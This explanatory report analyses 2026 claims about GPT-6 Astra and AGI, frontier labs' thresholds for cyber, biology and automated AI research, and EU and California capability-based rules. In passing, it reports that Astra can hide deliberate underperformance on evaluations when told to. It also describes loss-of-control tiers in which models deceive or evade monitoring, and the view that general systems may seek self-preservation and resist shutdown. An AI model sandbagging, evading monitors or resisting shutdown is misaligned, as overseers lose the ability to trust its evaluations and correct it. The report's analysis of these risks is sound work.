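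ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra played the games efficiently, needing fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of what people have to learn. When ARC Prize launched the test, it warned that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

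### Altman, Huang and Marcus

Information Age reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AGI "an irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast recorded before Brockman's briefing, and had said that declaring its arrival would have no significance. He still thought AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close. He and Brockman seem to have disagreed more about whether the label is useful than about what current models can do.

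Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, was less guarded, posting "AGI has arrived" on September 6. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", and accused him of trying to settle a scientific question by "corporate fiat". Forrester, which quoted the exchange, complained that Marcus had changed standards himself. He had helped write the definition of AGI that Hendrycks and colleagues published, but now relied on ten requirements from a bet, some of them closer to superintelligence.

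Forrester's complaint may be fair, but Marcus was right that Huang's post lacked evidence and a definition, whatever standard he prefers. Without a settled definition, it is also hard to deny confidently that Astra is AGI. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that she did not believe Astra was AGI because no definition or measure was stable enough to support that judgment. This is a good reason to reject the announcement, but it would apply equally to a claim that AGI was still decades away.

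### Why the claims need different evidence

The designation and the AGI claim had little in common beyond the model.

| | Critical in cybersecurity | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the claim | OpenAI, under its Preparedness Framework | Brockman, as a personal belief, and then Huang |
| Definition used | Two written conditions | None specified by either man |
| Main evidence | Security tests, including attempts on real products | Computer use and games without instructions |
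| Standard of proof | The company concludes that the model meets a condition | Brockman called the view "not unreasonable" |
| What follows from it | Stronger safeguards during development and release | Nothing under OpenAI's safety policy |

The best way to run a test also depends on whether it measures risk or general intelligence. In the cyber trials on real products, OpenAI gave Astra web access, a very high reasoning setting and up to 64 helper agents. That suits a safety test because a determined attacker would also use the best available setup. Using results obtained with such help to support claims about general intelligence requires more care, since some of the success may be due to the surrounding software.

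The security flaws Astra found would still be real even if it were poor at most jobs. Reasons to doubt that it attacked enough hardened systems to be Critical are also almost no evidence about whether it can do an accountant's work.

### What news reports got wrong

*Welcome to the AGI era* (Franzen, 2026), published in VentureBeat, reported that "the company says" Astra probably marks the beginning of AGI, and attached the charter's definition to the claim. Brockman had presented the claim as his own belief and left others to judge. OpenAI had not found that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work, but readers could easily conclude that it had, and that it had formally declared its founding goal met.

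The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) covered AGI, a government review and the Critical designation in one short article. It gave only the first of the two conditions for Critical and left out the requirement that the model succeed against "many" systems, which made the threshold look easier to reach. It ended by calling OpenAI's "own classification" the binding one. That is true of the cyber tier, but because the article opened with AGI, a reader might think OpenAI had also classified Astra as AGI. The article correctly explained that the government review was voluntary and that no agency had been asked to approve the model.

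Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, published two days before the release, contained a third error. Axios wrote that Astra represented a "critical" cybersecurity risk and that this was "the first time any model has posed such a risk". The tier describes what a model can do, and OpenAI had concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. OpenAI also applies the tier only to its own models, so the designation doesn't show whether other companies had built comparable models. Earlier in the article, Axios correctly described Astra as the first model that OpenAI had designated at this threshold.

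The Next Web later corrected its launch coverage, which had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent even though the scores came from different harnesses. But the correction opened with the claim that OpenAI had "declared the AGI era", repeating VentureBeat's mistake of treating Brockman's opinion as the company's position.

### Astra's other ratings and its successors

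OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology and chemistry, but only as a precaution. The model scored above the company's warning line on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge, but OpenAI suspects that two of those three have become too easy to be informative. On one test, Astra answered 63 per cent of the questions correctly, below the line of 80 per cent, but its score rose to 90 per cent when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. Counting refusals this way avoids mistaking them for inability, but may overstate the model's ability.

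Astra crossed none of the four warning thresholds for the Critical tier in biology. On a test of predicting how small changes to a protein would affect its function, it scored 0.40, below the threshold of 0.60. OpenAI describes these thresholds as preliminary.

Astra did not reach even the High threshold in AI self-improvement, although it solved 78 per cent of 41 real problems from OpenAI's research that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. The model that prompted talk of an AGI era was therefore at a different level in each of OpenAI's three tracked domains. The biology and self-improvement ratings are also less certain than they look, because Astra is good at hiding deliberate underperformance when told to.

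OpenAI does not appear to have changed the original Astra's ratings since October, but it has released stronger models. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, then launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that both are rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Of the two, only GPT-6.2 Astra reached High in self-improvement, and it is the first model OpenAI has released at that level.

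OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Sol as the company's efficient model "for everyday work". Sol had reached the Critical tier eleven weeks after OpenAI announced its first Critical model. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* suggests that OpenAI might need another level above Critical. Without one, the tier can't show how much more dangerous a later model's cyber abilities have become, and readers have to compare the test results themselves. Those results don't give a clear answer. The UK's AI Security Institute placed GPT-6.2 Astra among the strongest models for cyber work, while Irregular's tests showed no improvement over the original Astra.

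## Thresholds for automated AI research

GPT-6.2 Astra's High rating in self-improvement concerns a different kind of danger from its ratings in biology and cybersecurity. A model with a fairly narrow skill can help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. AI research is also only one profession, but it produces more capable AI, so thresholds in this domain come closer than any others to measuring general progress. Some are defined by the speed of that progress.

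Faster research could also bring every other danger sooner. OpenAI worries that its own oversight would fall behind, and Google DeepMind worries that society would become less able to manage AI risks.

### What each threshold requires

| Threshold | What reaches it | What the developer then plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Apply High-standard security controls |
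| OpenAI, Critical | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, for several months running | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Make a safety case; recommended Security Level 3 |
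| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost | Make a safety case; recommended Security Level 4 |
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the rate of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause | Take the company measures in its policy, and delay its work if it has a clear lead and no strong safety argument |

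OpenAI's High threshold is by far the lowest, because it requires a good assistant rather than a replacement. Anthropic's first condition is at the other extreme, because it covers the company's whole research staff. Google's automation threshold is harder to place because "any team" could mean at least one team or every team. Anthropic counts a model as competitive if it costs up to about five times as much as the staff it replaces, while Google requires roughly comparable costs. A model that could replace everyone at four times the price would therefore meet Anthropic's condition but probably not Google's.

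Much of the danger in this domain arises inside the company, where the model does the research. Google therefore requires an approved safety case both before release and before high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research. For its misuse thresholds, it requires one only before release. Google recommends less security for acceleration than for automation because it expects faster research to come from many models built into a company's working methods, so a thief who took only the weights would miss part of the benefit. A fully automated research team would be more valuable to steal, since someone with enough computers could soon use it to build much stronger systems.

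In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic intends its threshold for automated AI research to match its definition of a "highly capable" model, which carries an additional commitment. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer thinks it has a significant lead.

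OpenAI's halt at Critical looks stricter, but its effect would depend on how much research it covered. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that new security rules restricted work on GPT-6 Astra in August. Over the following week, the computing power that researchers used for Astra-class training fell by 59.2 per cent, but their increased use of other models offset about 85 per cent of the decline. If a halt covered only the Critical model, OpenAI could likewise move chips and staff to its other models and keep much of its research speed.

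### How a 9-fold gain becomes 81-fold

Anthropic's second condition requires AI to make two years of ordinary progress in one year. Anthropic's example starts with a year in which developers use 3 times as much computing power for training and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, which together are equivalent to a 9-fold increase in scale.

Two such years would multiply the scale by 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold one. In general, if the ordinary yearly gain is a factor of *g*, doubling the rate makes it *g²*.

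AI researchers can write better algorithms quickly, but new chips and power stations take time to build. If computing power in the example still grew only 3-fold in a year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in that year for the total to reach 81-fold. That equals three years of ordinary algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3).

OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a much larger acceleration than Anthropic's. OpenAI gives the example of a step like the one from o1 to o3 in four weeks, which implies that such a step would take about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. If the ordinary gain were 9-fold a year, progress at five times that pace would produce a gain of 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold, in a year. The companies use different baselines, so this comparison is rough, but a developer could clearly pass Anthropic's threshold long before it reached OpenAI's.

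Google's acceleration threshold has no number. "Substantially accelerating" could mean 30 per cent faster or three times as fast, so the company has more room for judgment and its decision is harder for outsiders to check.

### The revisions of April and July 2026

Anthropic has had trouble turning its threshold into a test. It revised its working definition of the threshold in version 3.1 of its policy, on April 2, 2026, just over five weeks after version 3.0 took effect. It called most of the edits clarifications, but acknowledged some substantive changes to make the definition better reflect what it had meant. It revised the threshold again in version 3.4, on July 8, and conceded that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

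In the July revision, Anthropic decided that steady or slowing AI progress does not cross the threshold, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools.

Its rule compares the current pace with two others: the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest pace that developers sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much. Call the yearly gains at those two speeds *g₀* and *g₁*. The current gain, *g*, has to satisfy

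*g ≥ (the larger of g₀ and g₁)².*

Suppose progress used to bring a 9-fold gain each year, but good ideas have become so scarce that people working without AI would now manage only 3-fold. AI tools keep the gain at 9-fold, which is twice the rate of progress people would make without them, since 9 is 3 × 3. But the threshold is twice the earlier rate, which was also 9-fold, so it is still 81-fold (9 × 9) and the company is far below it.

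Anthropic chose this definition of acceleration because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. If AI's help only offsets a slowdown from other causes, there may be good reason to expect the same steady pace next year. The definition is sensible, but it leaves out some of the danger. A company in this position would depend heavily on AI for its research, and its staff might understand less and less of the work. The slowdown might also be temporary. If a chip shortage caused it, for example, progress could accelerate with little warning once the shortage ended. Anthropic's separate threshold for misaligned AI partly covers the first problem, because it applies to systems that a company relies on heavily.

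Even with the July wording, someone has to estimate how fast AI would have advanced without AI's help, which nobody can observe. Rapid progress could also come from more staff, more chips or better working habits. Anthropic requires only that automation be a "plausible" cause of a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend be likely to lead to further acceleration. This makes it harder for the company to dismiss a real acceleration for lack of proof, but careful reviewers could still disagree about the same records.

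A developer also has to choose how long to wait for better evidence. OpenAI calls its superhuman researcher a "leading indicator" and the fivefold speed-up a "lagging indicator". A speed-up that has lasted for several months is fairly convincing, but by then the company has spent those months building stronger systems. Anthropic can act earlier because its definition counts a doubling that it "observe[s] or expect[s]", but the threshold may then rest on a forecast.

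### Research interns and research leaders

Public tests don't help much in judging whether a model has reached these thresholds. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Success rates rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to nearly 100 per cent fifteen months later. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that such benchmarks still can't show how much AI speeds up its own development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. Google DeepMind also plans to use its own research progress as evidence. It reasons that probably nobody will work much harder than Google to draw out a model's skill at AI research, whereas an attacker may work harder than Google to draw out its hacking skills.

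OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". The company uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

The figures behind the announcement mostly measure how much OpenAI's researchers use AI. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in the research organization, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices. Neither figure measures the quality of the work. Experiments per researcher had reached a record, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown. The most useful figure is probably that people had to intervene in more than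 half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Three days before that announcement, OpenAI had reported that Astra did not reach High in self-improvement. The two findings are compatible, because an intern who needs clear instructions and frequent correction is less useful than a mid-career engineer, but OpenAI based them on different evidence. For the High threshold, it judged Astra on five sets of tasks, such as fixing real research bugs, speeding up the training of a small language model and improving an existing one within five hours. Doing well at these tasks would not by itself show that Astra improves the output of every researcher, which is how OpenAI defines High. OpenAI also cautioned that success with the small model did not show that Astra could design and carry out a full-scale training run.

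Axios reported that OpenAI had, for the first time, given other models a significant role in supervising Astra's own training. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that at about the same time OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of the growing dangers and called for companies to slow down voluntarily.

Anthropic published its own measure, the R&D Automation Index, on September 17. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, which Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

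Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent. None of the measured work was at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AL5 would require AI to identify a problem, work out what to do, test a solution and put it into use without a person.

"Leads" overstates Claude's role, since a human still sets the task and oversees it. The jump from 1 to 26 per cent may also exaggerate how much Claude improved. If many tasks were already near the top of AL3 in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all into AL4. Still, Ghaffary calls the index the clearest sign so far that AI can help speed up the development of future models, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

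It is at least better evidence than Anthropic offered before. In its February 2026 Risk Report, the company argued that the risk from automated research was low, relying partly on a survey of how people used its models. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report, and therefore the criticism, covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models.

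### Why 26 per cent does not mean twice the speed

Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the rate of progress when it assessed Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in the same month as the index. This finding is compatible with AI collaborating on or leading nine-tenths of the company's research work, because the index measures how much of the work AI does, while the threshold measures how fast AI improves.

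A rule from computing called Amdahl's law shows why these can differ so much. Speeding up one part of a process helps only until the remaining parts take up most of the time. If a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times as fast, the whole process becomes

*1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)*

times as fast. Suppose that Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and nothing else changed. The whole process would then be 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times as fast.

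The work on which Claude only collaborates presumably gets faster too. As a rough illustration, assume that the tasks Claude leads take a fifth of the time they used to, that the 64 per cent on which it collaborates goes 1.5 times as fast, and that the last 10 per cent doesn't change. Research would then be about 1.7 times as fast, which is a huge gain for any company but still not a doubling. (This treats the index's shares as shares of time, which they may not be.)

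Anthropic warns in a footnote to its threshold that doubling researchers' productivity need not double the rate of progress. In the growth model in Google DeepMind's safety plan, the rate of progress rises with research effort to the power *λ*. If *λ* were 0.5, 1.7 times as much effort would speed up progress by only about 30 per cent, and doubling the rate would take four times the effort.

Both companies describe bottlenecks of this kind. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic, because Claude writes code faster than people can check it. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort, and thinks computing power may become a tighter limit. A bottleneck can also disappear. If Anthropic came to trust AI to review code, the pace might rise suddenly even if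 the share of code Claude writes barely changed.

### Which thresholds developers have reached

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI declared within a week of each other that a threshold of this kind had been reached. Anthropic did so in its stock market filing, and OpenAI did so by rating GPT-6.2 Astra High. OpenAI does not appear to have declared any model Critical in this domain.

Anthropic's statement is the more surprising because it came less than two months after the finding on Opus 5.5. The threshold's wording probably explains the change, because an expected doubling counts and the filing relied partly on expectations about future models. A company can therefore report no sustained doubling in September and meet the threshold in November without any single model causing the change. That would also explain the opposite verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2 a day earlier.

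METR's outside analysis gives the statement some support, since it found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. But the previous year is the wrong baseline for the threshold, because AI was already helping with research by then. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the speed-up came from automation.

The filing doesn't by itself require Anthropic to delay anything. Anthropic has promised to delay if it has clear evidence that its competitors are well behind, but OpenAI's announcement a week after the filing makes that hard to argue. It has also promised to match its competitors' precautions if all those with such models can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk. If neither condition holds, Anthropic may go ahead with its ordinary company measures.

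Google, which found no significant acceleration when it assessed Gemini 4 Argon, does not appear to have declared either of its thresholds reached.

### How much this says about AGI

These designations should do more than the biological ones of 2025 to change a person's estimate of how near AGI is, but how much depends heavily on which threshold a developer has reached. In the earlier example with Bayes' rule, a biological designation raised the probability of AGI within about three years from 10 to 14 per cent.

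Reaching OpenAI's High threshold would probably have a similar effect. A very good engineering assistant is almost certain to exist if AGI is near, but it could easily exist even if AGI is far off. If the chance of having such an assistant is 90 per cent when AGI is near and 50 per cent when it is not, reaching the threshold raises the estimated probability that AGI is near from 10 to about 17 per cent.

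Full replacement of a research staff would be much stronger evidence. Researchers have to choose questions, plan for months, learn from failures and notice when a result is too good to be true, and current systems are weak at several of these. If a developer had a 50 per cent chance of reporting such a replacement when AGI was near and a 2 per cent chance otherwise, a report would raise the same 10 per cent to about 74 per cent. These inputs are guesses, but the example shows why it matters which part of a threshold a developer has met. Nothing in the public account of Anthropic's filing suggests that its models could replace its whole research staff.

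A system could fully replace Anthropic's researchers and still fail at most of the economically valuable work in OpenAI's definition of AGI. AI research suits AI unusually well because much of it happens in code, and a program can often measure within hours whether a change worked. Work in a hospital ward or on a sales team can't be scored so quickly. Many people would expect such a system to soon build successors without its remaining weaknesses. They may be right, but the system itself would still not meet OpenAI's definition.

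A doubled rate of progress is even harder to translate into a claim about AGI, because it doesn't measure how much progress remains. If AGI was ten years away at the old pace, it is now five years away, but if it was forty years away, it is now twenty. People who already disagreed about how far away AGI was can accept every figure in the announcement and still disagree.

AGI could also arrive without any developer reaching the stricter thresholds. Google DeepMind's Competent AGI has to match only the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and a leading AI company's researchers are well above the median for their field. Even a system that could replace those researchers would meet neither Anthropic's replacement condition nor Google's automation threshold if it cost ten times as much as they do.

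## Laws and proposals that tie safety duties to general capability

A company could build a system that meets someone's definition of AGI but reaches no threshold in the company's safety policy, which would then impose no new duties. Some laws and proposals instead tie safety duties to general capability. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants AI to remain under human control, has proposed basing a system's safeguards on its general traits. The European Union and California use a general measure only to decide which developers must manage specific dangers.

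### Risk tiers from three traits

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) rates systems on three traits. Autonomy is the ability to carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions with little human oversight. Generality is a wide range of uses, including tasks the system was not trained for, and a strong ability to learn new tasks. Intelligence is expert-level performance on the tasks the system does best or, for a general system, on a broad range of tasks. A system's tier depends on how many of these traits it has to a high degree, except for a separate top tier that depends on computing power.

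| Tier | Trigger | Required for training | Required for deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT0 | Weak in all three traits | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities, including attempts to make the system misbehave |
| RT2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Official approval of a study showing that the risk of major harm is below a set level |
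| RT3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan in advance | Official certification of a mathematical proof that the system meets its specifications, including a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| RT4 | More than 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ per second in use | Banned until an international agreement lifts the limit | Same |

The institute placed AlphaFold in RT1 because it predicts protein structures better than any person but is neither general nor autonomous. GPT-3 was also in RT1, since it could discuss almost anything but made too many mistakes to count as intelligent. OpenAI's o3 was in RT2 because it was both general and good at doctoral-level science questions.

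The institute thinks the combination of all three traits is the main danger because only humans have it today. A system with all three could do roughly the range of things a person can, but faster and in many copies, and it might improve itself. It could also deceive people and make long-term plans. The institute expects such a system to try to preserve itself and acquire resources by default, because both would help it pursue its goals. A system that lacks one of the traits is easier to contain. For example, a trading program acts on its own but can't do much outside the market, and a chatbot that only answers questions needs a person to act on its advice.

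This reasoning works better for loss of control than for misuse. A criminal can supply the missing autonomy by doing the work with a chatbot's help. A program that only designed dangerous viruses would be strong only in intelligence, so it would be in RT1 with AlphaFold. By contrast, the institute lists MuZero, a program that learns to play games, as both general and intelligent. That would put it in RT2, where its developer would need an approved study of the risk of major harm. The audits at RT1 might reveal the danger of the virus program, but the scheme has no rule for then moving it to a higher tier. Its proponents could add one for particular uses, such as expert virology, which would bring domain thresholds back into the design.

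RT3 might amount to a ban. GPT-6 Astra is general, outperforms experts at some tasks and worked for hours without human direction in its cyber tests, so it would probably fall under RT3. Nobody knows how to prove mathematically that a neural network of that size will never resist being turned off. The institute replies that AI may soon write programs together with proofs that they are safe, and that specialised tools can deliver almost all of AI's benefits in the meantime. The first claim is a forecast, and if it is wrong, the scheme would still keep uncontrollable systems off the market but would mean giving up far more of AI's benefits.

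### The European Union's first step: who is covered

The EU's AI Act puts additional duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act therefore compares models with each other, whereas Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI compare systems with people. A model could lose its high-impact status because its competitors improved.

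Comparing capabilities directly is difficult, so lawmakers chose a stand-in. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Engineers often estimate the number for a language model as

*6 × N × D,*

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the line. But developers must also count the computing used to generate artificial training data and to fine-tune the model. If that added 2 × 10²⁴ operations, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the presumption would apply.

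Lawmakers knew that the compute threshold was imperfect. In a note to the Act, they described training compute as one relevant approximation of ability and said that regulators should adjust the threshold as algorithms and chips improve. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* gives the full text.

A developer whose model is above the threshold can present evidence that the model's capabilities don't create a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. It considers factors such as the model's training data, number of users, autonomy and access to tools. The developer can then ask the Commission to reconsider.

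### A score to replace the compute count

In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggested measuring capability more directly than by training compute, which they noted misses some causes of better performance, such as higher-quality data. They wrote the study for the Commission's research service, but it does not represent the Commission's position.

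Their method starts with a varied set of existing tests in subjects such as science, mathematics and programming. Principal component analysis, a statistical technique, identifies the few underlying dimensions that account for most of the differences between models. In earlier research that they cite, three dimensions explained 97 per cent of the variation. The analysis provides a weight *wᵢ* for each test score *bᵢ*, and the model's overall score is

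*S = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ.*

A model has high-impact capabilities if its score, *S*, is at least as high as a reference model's. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as an example but left the choice of reference model to the authorities. To save effort, a developer could stop testing a model that did badly on individual tests.

Suppose there are only two tests, weighted 0.6 and 0.4. A reference model that scores 50 and 70 has a total of 58. A new model that scores 65 and 50 has a total of 59, so it qualifies even though it scores 20 points lower on the second test. The total measures general strength and can hide a change in a particular skill.

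Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that programming tests would be a poor measure of biological abilities. They also leave open whether their method is suitable for deciding which models have systemic risk. They recommend updating the tests, reference model and procedure every six months. This seems necessary, because in February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, one of the six tests Hobbhahn and colleagues had suggested, was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

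### The second step: what developers must do

Once a model is covered, its developer's duties no longer depend on the model's computing power. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety chapter that applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. The chapter gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Developers who sign define their own tiers for each systemic risk.

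CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that these tiers must be measurable and based on what models can do. Developers decide how much risk is acceptable but must do so in advance, which is meant to stop them relaxing their standards when a release is near. They may release a model only if every systemic risk is at an acceptable level.

A developer may have to apply stronger safeguards to a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations than to one trained with 10²⁶ if the smaller model is better at helping people make biological weapons.

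### California's version

California's Senate Bill 53 also has two steps, but its first step is more rigid. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the law covers foundation models, which are broadly trained and adaptable to many tasks, if their training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10²⁶ operations. This threshold is ten times the European one and is part of the definition of a frontier model, whereas in Europe exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption.

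California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* also bases some duties on the developer's revenue. According to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, every developer of a frontier model must publish a basic transparency report, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework with their thresholds for catastrophic risk and their plans for reducing it. The act also requires these larger developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

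Legislators narrowed SB 53 as it progressed. An early analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee put the revenue threshold at $100 million, to avoid overburdening small startups. The committee's later analysis, *SB 53*, reports that legislators raised it to $500 million and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, in response to opponents' concerns. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that five to eight companies exceed the revenue threshold.

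Using revenue makes the law easy to apply, but a company's revenue does not reliably indicate how dangerous its model is. A startup with $50 million in revenue could train a frontier model that helps people build weapons without having to publish any capability thresholds for it.

### How OpenAI fits its policy to both laws

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework shows how a company can satisfy both sets of rules with one document. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, it applies only to models that the two laws cover.

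For models in scope, the company set three tiers in each of three domains:

| Tier | Cyber offence | Biology and chemistry | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May give material help with known methods of attack | Little more help than public sources, or minor help for experts | Completes complex tasks but below expert level; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations |
| 2 | Helps small groups scale up attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Helps people with basic training create a known threat | Roughly equals an expert on long, complex tasks; reliably evades several kinds of detection |
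| 3 | Exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or plans and carries out a new kind of attack from a broad goal | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without a person | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects; monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading human control |

In biology, tiers 2 and 3 closely match High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework. Tier 3 for cyber offence has the same two conditions as Critical, so GPT-6 Astra should be at that tier.

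The loss-of-control column resembles a general capability scale, rising from below expert to about expert to better than the best experts, much like the upper part of Google DeepMind's scale. It also combines general skill with the ability to avoid detection, and the two may not develop together. For example, Astra's skill at hiding deliberate failures doesn't show that it matches an expert on long projects. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for risks related to self-improvement.

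The laws also made OpenAI address persuasion again after it had stopped tracking that risk. The new document covers persuasion as harmful manipulation but sets no tiers for it, and OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI had to consider manipulation because of the laws' measure of general capability, but it still decided what that duty would involve.

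The definition of harm changed more than the capability thresholds did. The new document covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far less than the severe harm the Preparedness Framework covers. A lower harm threshold would normally call for a lower capability threshold, since a model needs less skill to help kill 60 people than 6,000. Yet the second biological tier is essentially OpenAI's existing High threshold. OpenAI can still judge the remaining risk unacceptable at a lower tier, but the tiers give little guidance on when it should.

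### Is a general measure worth its errors?

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that it is easy to check. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, and a regulator can compare the estimate with records of chip use. Testing for biological uplift takes much longer, and even afterward Anthropic couldn't clearly tell whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed its capability threshold. A general measure may also catch risks that nobody has described. If a new model has a dangerous ability that is on no company's list, its developer at least already has a duty to look for severe risks.

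A drawback of this approach is that developers of harmless general systems have to do the same safety work as developers of dangerous ones. The EU responds that few companies are affected. In a statement on the reference site EU Artificial Intelligence Act, the drafters of the Code's safety chapter wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these obligations. They also warned that the 10²⁵ threshold, which only a handful of models exceeded when lawmakers adopted it, might soon no longer keep the number of providers that small.

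The line can also become too lenient. If algorithms become *a* times as efficient each year, a capability that once needed *C₀* operations needs only

*C₀ ÷ aᵗ*

after *t* years. With a threefold gain each year, the figure in Anthropic's example of ordinary progress, a model that once took 10²⁵ operations would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later. Regulators would no longer presume that it had high-impact capabilities, although it could do everything the older model could. At the same time, cheaper chips would let more companies train models above the line, including models well behind the leaders. Because of these opposite errors, moving the number up or down can't fix both.

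The European Commission can correct for problems with the EU's compute threshold by changing it, adding other indicators or designating individual models, although the threshold was still 10²⁵ floating-point operations in the text of July 2026. In California, legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the bill covered. Instead, the state's technology department recommends changes each year, which take effect only if the Legislature acts on them.

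None of these corrections deals well with a dangerous narrow model. The definition of a general-purpose model on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Annex XIII* page requires "significant generality", so the Commission can't use this power to designate a program that only designs pathogens, however dangerous it is. California's law wouldn't cover such a program either, because it isn't a foundation model and might need far less computing power. Governments would have to regulate it separately, for example through rules on biological design tools or on companies that sell made-to-order DNA.

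An error in measuring general capability does less damage under the two-step laws than under the Future of Life Institute's scheme. If the EU wrongly includes a harmless model, its developer has to assess risks that turn out to be small. Under the institute's scheme, a miscount of traits may leave a developer needing a mathematical proof that nobody can provide, or may mean that a system that needs strict controls gets only an audit.

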